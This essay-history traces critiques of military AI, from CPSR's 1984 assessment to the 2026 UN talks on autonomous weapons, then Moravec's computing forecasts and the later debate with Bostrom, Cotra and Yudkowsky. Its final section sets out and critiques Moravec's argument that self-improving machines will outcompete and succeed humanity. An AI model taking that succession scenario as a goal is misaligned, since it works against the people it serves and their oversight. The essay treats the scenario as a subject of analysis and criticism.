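Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) grew out of discussions in 1981 among researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, who feared that a computer error could start a nuclear war. In 1984 three CPSR members, computer engineer Severo Ornstein, computer scientist Brian Smith and anthropologist Lucy Suchman, wrote an assessment of DARPA's plan. Computers and People (1985) reprinted it from Communications of the ACM. The three objected to relying on automated decisions in critical situations where there might be no way to decide reliably, "with computers or with humans". They did not oppose military research as such, and they accepted that AI was a powerful technology.

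Their first argument was about unforeseen events. A friend following your directions to your house can deal with fallen trees, accidents or flat tyres that you didn't mention, by drawing on experience that neither of you could have listed beforehand. The expert systems of the 1980s had only the rules that people had written for them, so an unexpected event could trigger a bizarre response. American missile warning systems had already raised false alarms because of a moonrise, a flock of geese, a failing chip and a training tape that an operator had loaded on the wrong drive.

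DARPA's planners had noticed the same weakness. They described a radar used in a recent conflict that was meant to track every approaching aircraft. The other side, which had the same radar, sent aircraft in groups of four that split up as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the midpoint of each group until it lost all four aircraft, and programmers at home needed several days to fix the fault. The planners concluded that the armed forces needed more flexible computers. They expected expert systems to help because people could change the rules quickly, though a new rule would fix only a failure that someone had already seen.

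The land vehicle's trouble with dirt and low sun supports what Ornstein, Smith and Suchman said about the technology of their time. Their more general claim, that any computer system can respond appropriately only to a limited range of situations, proves less, because the same is true of people. Modern systems learn from examples and can cope with many scenes that no programmer described, as civilian driverless cars do every day. Whether to trust a machine with a decision therefore depends on how often and how badly it fails at that task compared with a person, and on whether anyone can step in.

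The second argument was about time. DARPA expected faster battles to make commanders rely more on computers, and thought that a defence against nuclear missiles would have to be almost completely automatic. The CPSR authors pointed out that the false alarms had ended harmlessly because people had always had enough time to recognise them. Automating the response to make it faster removes that time. They also quoted an April 1984 Senate hearing on space-based lasers, where Senator Joseph Biden began to ask what would happen if the president made a mistake and DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, replied, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake."

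This argument is very strong for missile defence, where a decision may take seconds and cannot be undone, but weaker for a scout that can stop and wait for instructions. It closely resembles Norbert Wiener's warning about machines that act too fast for their operators to correct. Wiener is not among the assessment's three references, so any influence is undocumented.

Ornstein, Smith and Suchman also accused their own profession of misleading policymakers. They said that when researchers failed to give a machine "reasoning" or "understanding", they tended to redefine the word to fit what the machine could do. Others, such as Jacky, took related arguments to the public. His *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* lists his writings from those years, including a 1985 Atlantic article on why software would be a serious problem for the planned missile defence.

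### Sharkey and the campaign for a ban

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist at the University of Sheffield and a well-known judge on the television contest Robot Wars, took up the issue more than twenty years after the assessment. In August 2007 he warned in The Guardian that armed forces wanted to give machines the power of life and death, and he called for international rules. The United States was already using armed drones, but people chose the targets by remote control. Sharkey was concerned about the next step in the Pentagon's published plans, in which robots would do more of this themselves.

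In 2009 Sharkey founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. ICRAC then helped form the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that launched publicly in London in April 2013.

Suchman took part in both debates. She joined ICRAC, and in April 2016 she addressed government experts in Geneva on whether an autonomous weapon could tell fighters from civilians. She argued that soldiers do this by understanding their situation, and that nobody can specify in advance everything that might matter. This applies the argument about directions to a friend's house to the laws of war. Two years later, she and Asaro helped write an open letter supporting Google employees who opposed the company's work on drone video for the Pentagon.

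Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology, the best-known academic defender of research on autonomous weapons, also has a link to the Autonomous Land Vehicle. In the 1990s he worked on a DARPA programme for unmanned ground vehicles that Roland and Shiman present as a revival of the project, this time with the Army's full backing.

These careers link the two debates, but they do not show that the campaign came out of CPSR. CPSR mainly feared an accidental nuclear war between two governments. Sharkey was thinking of robots that hunt individual people, and he came to the subject through military plans of the 2000s.

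### Could a robot obey the laws of war better than a soldier?

Arkin presented his case in a 2007 technical report and in the book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He began with the conduct of soldiers. In a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by Army medical staff, fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. About one in ten admitted to mistreating them. A robot does not get angry or want revenge for a dead friend. It also has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot first.

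Arkin designed a program to exploit these advantages and called it an ethical governor, after the device that limits the speed of a steam engine. Before the robot can fire, the governor checks the proposed attack against two sets of rules. The robot's orders and rules of engagement must require the attack, and no rule drawn from the laws of war may forbid it. If its orders are to destroy tanks, for example, the robot may fire at a tank in an empty field but not at one parked next to a hospital.

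Arkin's team tested the governor in simulation. One scenario came from Afghanistan in 2006, when American forces watched a large group of Taliban at a funeral and did not attack because they were in a cemetery. The governor also blocked the attack. But a simulated robot can be told that there is a cemetery below, whereas a real one would have to recognise the place and the people. Sharkey concentrated on recognition in his reply.

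In articles from 2008 onwards, Sharkey argued that no robot could reliably distinguish civilians from fighters. Treaty law defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant, which gives programmers no positive description to use, so better cameras would not be enough. He also divided the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and angle of attack that would hurt the fewest bystanders, and a computer might help with that. The hard problem is deciding whether the military gain justifies hurting any of them. There is no common measure for comparing the two, and a court cannot punish a robot if the decision is wrong.

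Sharkey also objected to Arkin's vocabulary. Arkin's design includes a variable named "guilt", which rises after unexpected civilian harm and restricts the robot's use of weapons. In 2012 Sharkey used Arkin's work as a case study of how words like "ethical" and "humane" lead people to overestimate machines. CPSR members had made the same complaint about the word "reasoning".

Arkin is right to compare robots with real soldiers, not perfect ones, but the survey is evidence only about the soldiers. He accepted that robots were not ready and favoured a moratorium until they could do better than soldiers, while Sharkey wanted a ban. Sharkey's objection about recognition was sound in 2008 but grows weaker as machine perception improves. Better sensors will not solve the hard problem of proportionality. Human commanders have no scale for measuring it either, but a court can ask them to justify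 their decisions. Arkin's proposal also has a political weakness. Soldiers commit some atrocities in defiance of orders, but they are ordered to commit others. A government that orders an atrocity can remove the ethical governor from its robots, which will then carry out the order.

### The Geneva decision and the meaning of "autonomous"

Arkin and Sharkey debated in Geneva in May 2014, when governments held their first expert meeting on autonomous weapons. The meeting took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so a few can block what most want.

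This happened again in November 2026. Before that month's review conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel argued that existing law was enough, according to Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* ("Who decides to fire?"). Some delegations rejected even the word "negotiate", and Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on "develop".

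Early on 21 November the conference gave government experts two years to write a text. They will also recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The agreement is real progress after twelve years of talks about whether to write rules, but so far it does not prohibit any weapons.

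The experts will also have to agree on what the rules apply to, because people have used "autonomous" in incompatible ways. The Red Cross looks at two functions, selecting a target and attacking it. By its definition, a drone is an autonomous weapon if a person only activates it and the drone then performs both functions itself. That person may know what kind of target the drone is looking for, but not whom it will hit or when. Al Bayan explains that a drone that flies itself to the battlefield does not meet this definition if an operator then picks the target and orders the shot.

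DARPA's 1983 definition includes the scout, which attacks nothing, and a cruise missile flying to a target that a planner has chosen. The Red Cross definition excludes both. However, Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that some autonomous weapons do not use AI. A gun that fires at anything matching a stored heat pattern meets the Red Cross definition even if it does none of the planning or reasoning that DARPA required.

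Some governments have defined autonomous weapons much more narrowly. In 2018 China listed the features of the weapons it considered unacceptable, including that nobody could stop them once they had started. A manufacturer could escape such a rule by fitting an off switch. British military doctrine of 2017 reserved "autonomous" for systems that understand a commander's higher-level intent, and Britain said it had no plans to build any. Definitions like these are closer to personal autonomy, the ability to choose one's own ends, and a ban based on them would affect few weapons or none.

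A broad definition has the opposite problem, because it would cover the automatic guns that many warships carry against incoming missiles, and navies will not give those up. The Red Cross therefore proposes banning only weapons that directly target people and weapons with unpredictable effects. For the rest, it would limit the kinds of target, the area and the length of time, and require an effective way to switch the weapon off. The conference president, Julien Thöni, likewise expects the experts to separate weapons that international law can prohibit from those it can only regulate.

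Even with two levels, some cases will be hard to classify. Suppose an operator marks a truck on a screen, jamming cuts the radio link, and the drone's software follows the truck for the last kilometre. A person selected that target. But if the truck passes behind a building and the software locks on to a similar truck coming out, the machine has in effect selected a new target, although nobody designed it to. A rule limited to weapons designed to select targets would miss this drone, while a rule for all weapons with tracking software would cover many weapons that armies already use.

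In 2016, Suchman and Jutta Weber instead suggested treating autonomy as a feature of people and machines working together. A regulator would then also ask what the operator can see, how long she has to decide, and whether she can stop the attack. An operator who has five seconds to approve each target on a list formally selects the targets, but has little chance of noticing that one of them is a school bus.

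## Hans Moravec's estimates of when computers would match the brain

DARPA's planners calculated in 1983 that a scout vehicle's vision programs would need computers hundreds of times faster than any conventional machine. Hans Moravec had run into the same problem in the 1970s as a graduate student at Stanford, while trying to make a vehicle with a television camera drive itself around obstacles. He decided that slow computers were holding back AI as a whole. To find out how slow they were, he estimated how much computing a human brain does and when computers would match it, a point he called human equivalence.

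Moravec kept revising these estimates until the late 1990s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used one of them in an early paper on superintelligence. In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra used a similar method in a forecast that people concerned with AI risk argued about for years.

### Computing power or missing theory

According to Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), John McCarthy, his adviser at Stanford, wrote in many essays that existing computers were good enough for human-level AI. McCarthy thought the field lacked theory, and joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. At the time of the Serbelloni conference, he also believed that the fundamental discoveries were still to come.

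Slow computing limited Moravec's own experiments with a computer-driven vehicle. Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, an essay he revised in 1978, explained that his program took several minutes to process each picture, and the vehicle moved about two feet between pictures. He often needed tens of pictures to learn whether a change to the program had helped, so a test ran for hours. Taking pictures closer together would almost certainly have improved the driving and needed very little extra programming, but each test would have taken days or weeks.

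Moravec thought the shortage of computing power distorted the whole field. Researchers spent years looking for shortcuts that would run on slow machines, without evidence that such shortcuts existed. He compared them to people trying to design a perfect aeroplane from first principles. With enough power, he wrote, even a shingle will fly, and engineers can improve the aerodynamics once it is in the air. He also suspected that his colleagues avoided discussing the shortage because admitting it might make AI look impractical and lose them funding.

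Moravec's evidence came from vision, where he knew which operations he wanted and could time them. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, the part of intelligence that interested McCarthy most. Nobody in 1978 knew what operations common sense requires, and so could not estimate how long a PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, would take to perform them.

### A gap of a million

The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so Moravec treated what the eye sees as an image of a million points. One simple operation on such an image subtracts the local average from every point, which brings out the edges. He judged that the visual cortex is a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one such operation, and that the eye handles ten images a second. By this estimate, human vision performs 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 operations on million-point images every second.

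A carefully written program on the PDP-10 took at least 160 seconds to perform one of these operations. Reaching the required 10,000 operations a second would take a computer 1.6 million times faster. Moravec then allowed that a program could skip some operations on some parts of the picture, and reduced the figure for vision to about 100,000 PDP-10s.

Moravec also estimated the capacity of the whole brain. He assumed that it has 40 billion neurons and that each can switch between firing and not firing a thousand times a second, which gives 40 trillion bits of change a second. He rated the PDP-10 at about 8.5 million bits a second by the same measure. The ratio is 4.7 million, which he described as about a million. He presented this as a second derivation of the same factor, but his other estimate, 1.6 million, covered only vision, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

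Moravec used prices to estimate when computers would close the gap. In 1978, $1,000 bought the parts for a computer slightly less powerful than a PDP-10, so $1 million bought the parts for a thousand of them. Matching the brain would take a million, so prices had to fall a thousandfold to bring the total down to $1 million. The price of an electronic switch had fallen tenfold every five years since 1950, and at that rate a thousandfold fall would take 15 years. Moravec expected it to take ten, because microprocessors were about to go into cars and washing machines and mass production would speed up the decline. A computer as powerful as the human brain would then cost $1 million in about 1988.

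Moravec's forecast was far too optimistic. He had expected $1 million to buy the power of a million PDP-10s, each running roughly a million instructions a second, for a total of about a trillion. In *The Universal Robot*, he put the power of the Cray 2, a world-leading supercomputer of the later 1980s, at a billion operations a second, a thousandth of that total.

### From the retina to the whole brain

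For his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec started again from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand it better than almost any other part of the nervous system, and it does something that robot vision programs also do. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, gives the later version of the calculation:

1. The retina sends about a million signals down the optic nerve, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image.
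2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a whole image takes 100 million.
3. The retina handles about ten images a second. Matching it takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

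The first three steps compare a known circuit with working programs, and any error in them is probably modest. The fourth assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Moravec could have scaled by the number of neurons instead. He estimated that the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000, which would bring the total down to a trillion instructions a second. Scaling by volume raises the requirement a hundredfold, which delays human equivalence by about ten years if computing power doubles every 18 months. His 1988 estimate, 10 trillion, lay between the two results.

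In 1998 several readers challenged a paper based on this chapter. Anders Sandberg, who worked on models of the brain, pointed out that the retina is flat and highly specialised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute much more. His own estimate, which counted signals between columns of cortical neurons, was 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec answered that the result of a computation matters, not the number of switching events that go into it. He defended using volume to compare the retina with the brain, arguing that evolution can produce two small neurons as easily as one large one and should therefore get the most computing out of a given volume. But he admitted that the retina could mislead in either direction, because evolution may have perfected it for something as important as sight, or the need to be thin and transparent may have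 limited it.

Even if Moravec's estimate were correct, it would give only the speed of the hardware. The economist Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, noted that Moravec's examples of AI improving with faster machines, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many researchers had avoided because the work needed so much computing. Those researchers chose problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, and faster machines might not help there. Hanson also asked why, if Moravec was right, funders should not fire most AI researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

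In Moravec's example, 1,000 researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, and computing power per dollar doubles every year. Their computers reach 100 million MIPS in year 20. If the funder instead keeps only ten researchers and gives each a machine costing a hundred times as much, their computers reach that level in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people, however good, could do enough trial and error by then. This was a large concession, because if AI also needs years of work by many people, the hardware date is only the earliest date for human-level AI, which could come much later.

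### What Moravec predicted in 1988

Moravec's 2004 retrospect, his two books and the 1978 essay give this sequence:

| Year of estimate | Operations a second needed | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | About 10¹² | A million linked microprocessors, costing a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| 1978 | About 10¹² (a million PDP-10s) | A $1 million multiprocessor | About 1988 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
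| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Moravec's predicted dates changed partly because he changed his mind about who would pay for the computer. In 1974 he imagined a programme on the scale of the Apollo moon landings. By the mid-1980s he no longer expected even a dedicated AI supercomputer, so he asked when ordinary buyers could afford the necessary power. Between 1988 and 1998 his estimate of the computing power needed rose tenfold, but his date for a personal computer stayed the same because computing costs had started to fall faster.

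Moravec later remembered his early forecasts as more cautious than they were. In 2004 he recalled thinking at the end of the 1970s that a supercomputer could reach human equivalence in about 20 years, given an effort like that of the nuclear weapons laboratories. His 1978 essay gave figures of ten years and $1 million.

Moravec also recalled predicting in 1988 that a $10,000 computer would have the power to match the brain by about 2020 or 2030, whereas critics say he predicted human-level AI by 2010. *Mind Children* explains both dates. Moravec wrote there that if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would perform 10 trillion operations a second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. The price would thus fall ten-thousandfold in about 20 years, or tenfold every five, so a $10,000 machine would arrive around 2025, in the middle of the range he remembered.

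The critics' date of 2010 is therefore the book's date for an expensive supercomputer. The book gives 40 years for human equivalence, meaning 2028. Kirkus Reviews quoted its opening statement that robots with human intelligence would be common "within fifty years", or by 2038. In a 1995 *Wired* interview archived by Elon University, Moravec expected that by around 2040 there would be no job that people could do better than robots. He did suggest elsewhere that there would be truly smart machines by 2010, but he based that date on a loose analogy with the pace of evolution.

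Moravec's supercomputer forecast came true early. He noted that in 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured their combined speed at over 10 trillion operations a second.

### Bostrom's lower bound

Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) set out the case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. He cited Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations a second, explained the retina calculation behind it, and used the figure as the minimum computing power that human-level AI would probably need.

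Bostrom added an upper bound. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, and signals cross each synapse about 100 times a second. If each signal carries 5 bits, the total is 2.5 × 10¹⁷ bits a second, which he rounded to 10¹⁷. This bound is higher than Moravec's figure because it is for simulating each neuron individually. Moravec's figure works out at 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which is too few to simulate one, so it depends on efficient programs that imitate what groups of a thousand neurons achieve together.

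The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 trillion operations a second. Reaching 10¹⁴ required a machine 67 times faster, or about six doublings. Bostrom expected this between 2004 and 2008, depending on whether computing power doubled every 12 or 18 months, and he expected 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024. He allowed up to another decade for AI researchers to get such machines to themselves. He treated software separately, and made what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's learning methods by about 2012.

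The earlier date for the hardware was right. In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, enough to match Moravec's estimate of the brain's power. He also noted that general AI had seen no dramatic breakthrough.

Moravec had already answered this in 1998, when he wrote that nobody would tie up a rare $20 million machine to imitate one human being when millions of real ones were available cheaply. That is a reasonable explanation for 2005, and it is why he cared more about the price of computers than about speed records. But it also protects his theory from an awkward result. In 2008 Bostrom clarified that he had outlined only one side of the case, and that he thought superintelligence by 2033 was less than 50 per cent likely.

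### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra wrote her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review Scott Alexander published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, explains her model. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could do what people do, and how fast the computation available to developers was growing. She used these estimates to calculate when developers would have enough computation to train such an AI.

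Cotra based her forecast on biological anchors, which are estimates that start from the computing done by brains or by evolution. For one group of anchors, she estimated the computing needed to train a system about as powerful as a brain, which varied depending on whether the system had to plan over seconds or over years. For an extreme anchor, she added up the computing done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. She then took a weighted average of the anchors, and the result centred on the 2050s.

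Cotra kept Moravec's basic procedure of estimating a computing requirement from biology and extending a trend until it meets that requirement. Her largest change was to count the computation needed to train an AI instead of the speed needed to run one. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train. A computer running at 10¹⁴ operations per second, Moravec's figure for the brain, would need about 32 years to do that. So someone could own a computer as fast as a brain, by Moravec's estimate, and still have no practical way to produce an intelligent program with it. Cotra also included growth in spending and improvements in algorithms, while Moravec had mainly extended the trend in hardware prices.

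The shared method does not show that Cotra got hers from Moravec. It was her critics who put the two side by side.

### The trick that never works

The best-known attack on the method is Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). Part of it is a conversation set in 1988 between Yudkowsky and an imaginary Moravec, who predicts strong AI in about 2010.

Yudkowsky argues that the date of human-level AI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph of the first and almost no information about the other two. The brain's computing power does not determine the date, because evolution produces inefficient designs. Someone who really understood intelligence could probably build it with less computing power than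 a brain uses, while someone who understood very little might need far more.

Moravec could reasonably reply that, because computing power grows so fast, even two tenfold errors in the same direction would move the date by only about seven years. But this works only for errors of about that size. If ignorance about algorithms leaves the requirement uncertain by a factor of a million, that is 20 doublings, or 30 years at 18 months each. The disagreement is about how large the uncertainty is, and in 1988 nobody could have shown that it was small.

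Some readers objected that Yudkowsky had been unfair to Moravec, who had predicted human equivalence on an affordable machine around 2028. They were right about the book, but the correction weakens Yudkowsky's example more than his argument, since Moravec knew no more about the algorithms of 2028 than about those of 2010. Alexander had also used the 2010 date in February 2022, when he first wrote about Cotra's report. *Hans Moravec*, an index page for Alexander's blog, quotes him as writing that Moravec "said 2010".

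By 2026 Alexander could compare Cotra's assumptions with what had happened, and he concluded that most had held up very well. AI had improved mainly because companies built enormous data centres, as she expected. She had come close on how much they would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper, but her date was still about twenty years too late.

The main error was in the rate of algorithmic progress, meaning how quickly researchers learn to get the same result from less computation. The model assumed an improvement of about 30 per cent a year, but the actual figure was about 200 per cent. Cotra had relied largely on a study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68 per cent a year. She lowered that rate because she suspected that progress towards general AI would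 be slower than progress on a narrow, well-defined task, but it turned out to be faster. Alexander explains that researchers had already found most of the easy savings on the old image task, while the newest AI systems still had plenty of room for improvement.

Cotra's model projected that effective computation, meaning computation adjusted for better algorithms, would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Alexander puts the required increase at about twelve factors of ten, which would take 22 years at the projected rate and 12 at the measured one. Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model gave a median date of 2043. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into that update in 2025, the date moved to 2030.

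In a review, Alexander judges Yudkowsky partly right. Yudkowsky expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant, and none had by February 2026. But he also argued, correctly, that the 2050s were too late, because either deep learning would pay off sooner or people would find something better.

Yudkowsky also correctly identified the weak point. Algorithmic progress is the growth of knowledge about building AI, one of the two things he said Moravec could not extrapolate, and it is where Cotra's forecast went wrong. But "never works" is too strong for a model that gives 2030 once its growth rates are corrected, even though that correction was made with hindsight. Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, but her report still gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider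 most likely.

### Moravec's forecast in 2026

Moravec was right about the hardware, which reached his 1988 target well before 2030. By the early 2020s, graphics cards costing around $1,000 performed tens of trillions of operations a second. Cards in that price range also pass his 1998 target of 100 trillion, counting the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use. The comparison is generous because graphics cards reach such speeds only on very regular calculations, while Moravec measured general-purpose computers. Gwern, an essayist who has long defended the importance of computing power, calls the 1988 price forecast "remarkably accurate" in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026).

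However, companies train the leading AI models of 2026 in data centres and mostly run them there too. Moravec thought researchers would have to wait until a brain's worth of computing became cheap. He did not foresee that investors would pay for millions of times more computing than one researcher could afford. This is closer to the Apollo-scale effort he gave up on in the 1970s than to the personal computer he wrote about in 1988.

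He was also wrong about what kind of programs would succeed. In the 1998 exchange he wrote that more specialised ways of organising control and learning seemed much superior to neural nets for robots. Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026), an account of a profile by Dan Kagan-Kans in New York magazine, reports that Moravec had expected advanced AI to consist of hand-designed modules. In the 1980s Geoffrey Hinton was developing neural networks a short walk from Moravec's office at Carnegie Mellon, and Moravec considered the work a dead end. He now jokes about how quickly it succeeded. When Kagan-Kans asked whether the 1988 prediction still held, Moravec said things were more or less on course and would not take much longer.

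AI systems already match people on some tasks. In February, Alexander described them as close to completing tasks that take a person a day, and by the end of the year they often finished software tasks of that length or longer. They also write, program and reason well, but robots still cannot do much of the ordinary physical work that people do. Moravec expected progress to start with perception and movement, which evolved first, so the order surprised him even if the date did not. It is too early to judge his 1995 forecast that robots would outdo people at every job by around 2040.

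Moravec named several dates, which made it more likely that one of them would look good. Anyone who counts 2028 as a success for his method should also count 1984 and 1988 as failures, since the same reasoning produced them and both were decades too early. The 1984 date depended on a huge programme that nobody funded, but the 1988 date, forecast in 1978, had no such condition. His side of the argument with McCarthy has held up better. More computing power turned out to be essential to human-level performance on many tasks, and it arrived well before anyone had a full theory of intelligence.

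Forecasters can now measure how much AI research machines are already doing, which is more direct than making comparisons with the brain. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that an intelligence explosion of the kind I. J. Good described will start in 2027. The group changed its estimate in response to this kind of evidence.

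## Moravec's argument that robots will succeed humans, and Bill Joy's response

In the last part of his 1978 essay, Moravec argued that once machines could do everything people do, they would replace us, and that we should be pleased about it. He made the same case in his books *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1998). The software engineer Bill Joy found this forecast believable and appalling. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay for *Wired*, he used it to argue that scientists should give up some kinds of research.

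### How machines outgrow people

Moravec assumed that machines with human abilities would eventually cost no more than pocket calculators. His argument from there has five steps:

1. A machine costs far less to produce and maintain than a person. It can specialise in one job, never tires, and can work in places where keeping people alive is expensive, such as the deep ocean and outer space.
2. Machines can work as programmers and engineers. They will improve their own hardware and software, so each generation will be smarter and cheaper than the last.
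3. Societies compete much as organisms do, and those that expand fastest sooner or later dominate.
4. A society with more machines per person expands faster, because it spends less on supporting people.
5. Over time, the ratio of people to machines approaches zero.

Moravec's main example was space. Sending the Pioneer probe to Jupiter had cost much less than sending men to the Moon. He argued that a human colony in orbit would need air, artificial gravity and pleasant surroundings, whereas machines could turn lunar material into automatic factories and double their numbers much sooner. He expected the first societies in space to mix people and machines, but thought the people would become "a parasitic drag". He wrote that in the end "a direct descendant of our culture, but not our genes, inherits the universe".

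The second step is close to Good's intelligence explosion, but Moravec's conclusion requires only a modest but lasting difference in growth rates. It also does not depend on the machines having a badly chosen goal, which was Wiener's worry. Moravec thought people would be outclassed "regardless of how benevolent these machines are made", because a society whose machines looked after many people would lose ground to one whose machines did not.

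### Does a shrinking share mean extinction?

The ratio of people to machines can approach zero while the number of people rises. Suppose a society starts with equal numbers of each, and that people double every 50 years and machines every five. After a century there are four times as many people and about a million times as many machines, or roughly 260,000 machines for each person. Nobody in this example has died early or become poorer. To show that people would go extinct, and not just be outnumbered, Moravec needed to show that the machines would take what people need to live.

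Moravec gave different accounts at different times of what would happen to humans. In *The Universal Robot*, he expected industry to move into space and leave the Earth as a nature preserve, which the machines would subsidise. *Robot* is grimmer. In a passage that Joy quotes, Moravec wrote that North American mammals wiped out almost all of South America's marsupials within a few thousand years of a land bridge joining the continents. In a completely free market, he wrote, robot companies would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. He added that governments could tax the robot industries and support people "in high style", perhaps for a long while.

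Moravec's comparison with marsupials is weaker than it sounds. South and Central America still have around a hundred species of opossum, and one has spread north as far as Canada. Humans also design robots, write the laws that govern them and own shares in the companies that make them, while neither group of mammals had that kind of control over the other. People who own robot companies, or land that the companies want, would become richer as prices rose. But people who live by selling their labour would be in trouble, because if a robot can do an hour's work for ten cents of electricity, nobody will pay a person much more than that to do it.

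The "parasitic drag" may also be very small. If one machine economy reinvests everything and grows by 20 per cent a year, while a rival that starts at the same size spends a thousandth of its output on people and grows by 19.98 per cent, the first would need more than 4,000 years to become twice as large as the second. The drag also shrinks as an economy grows, because supporting a fixed number of people takes a smaller share of its output. Competition is most dangerous early on, when people's needs still take up much of that output.

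Moravec therefore argues convincingly that the human share will shrink, but much less convincingly that humans will go extinct. His argument also depends on nobody being able to set rules for all the competitors. A single government, or a group of governments able to inspect one another, could require every machine society to support people, so that none would gain an advantage by refusing. Moravec did not show that this was impossible. But it would be risky to rely on a rule that has to hold everywhere and indefinitely, and a government can collect taxes only while it is stronger than those it taxes.

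### Why Moravec welcomed the outcome

Moravec gave three reasons why his forecast, if it came true, would not be a catastrophe. First, the machines would probably take with them everything we value, including the information in our minds and genes, and could recreate a human community if they had reason to. Second, individuals die anyway and can live on only through their children and their culture, so they should want that culture to become as capable as possible. Third, a larger, more capable civilisation would be more likely to survive a deadly virus, an asteroid or an alien invasion.

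Moravec's claim about preserving human culture is hard to reconcile with his forecast. If competition removes people because they slow a society down, it should also remove any archive or habit that does the same. An archive may take so few resources to store that it survives, but a file containing someone's genome is not a living person. The argument from disasters is better, and gives a good reason to build capable machines and settle other planets, but not obviously a reason to let the machines replace us.

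The remaining argument is that the machines would be our children. In 1991 Moravec described two kinds of human heredity, one in DNA and the other in culture, which is passed on through example, language and books. Robots would inherit only the second, but he thought it already carried far more information than the first. Parents usually care whether their children can be happy or suffer, however, and a machine could inherit every book ever written without being able to do either. Ross Quillian's pledge of loyalty to intelligent life in any medium, which *Life* printed in 1970, also left open whether such life could be happy or suffer.

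### Moving a mind into a machine

Moravec also proposed a way for people to join the machines. He rejected genetic engineering because protein survives only in a narrow range of temperatures and pressures. Instead, he imagined an operation on a patient who is awake. The surgeon, probably a machine, examines a clump of about 100 neurons near the surface of the brain and writes a program that simulates it. Wires give the program the same inputs as the neurons, so the surgeon and patient can check that the outputs match. The surgeon then places relays around the clump and hands the patient a button. Pressing it disconnects the neurons and connects the program in their place.

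If the patient presses the button several times and notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the neurons and moves on to the next clump. At the end, the whole mind runs on the computer, and the patient has never lost consciousness. Moravec assumed in the same essay that the brain has 40 billion neurons. That makes 400 million clumps, so a surgeon who replaced one every second would need nearly 13 years. In his 1991 version, a robot hand covered with microscopic instruments works down through the brain layer by layer.

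Pressing the button cannot show whether the patient is still conscious, because an accurate simulation sends the same signals as the neurons did, so the patient will say that nothing has changed either way. The philosopher John Searle told the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 1998, in a conversation that Joy witnessed, that robots could not be conscious. If Searle was right, the patient's experience would fade during the operation while the patient went on reporting that all was well. The transfer works if consciousness depends only on what the neurons do.

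Copying a mind raises a separate problem. Moravec suggested sending a mind to the Moon by radio and noted that, if the original kept running, two people would share all their memories up to the departure. Each would presumably object to being switched off, and the copy's survival would probably not console the original.

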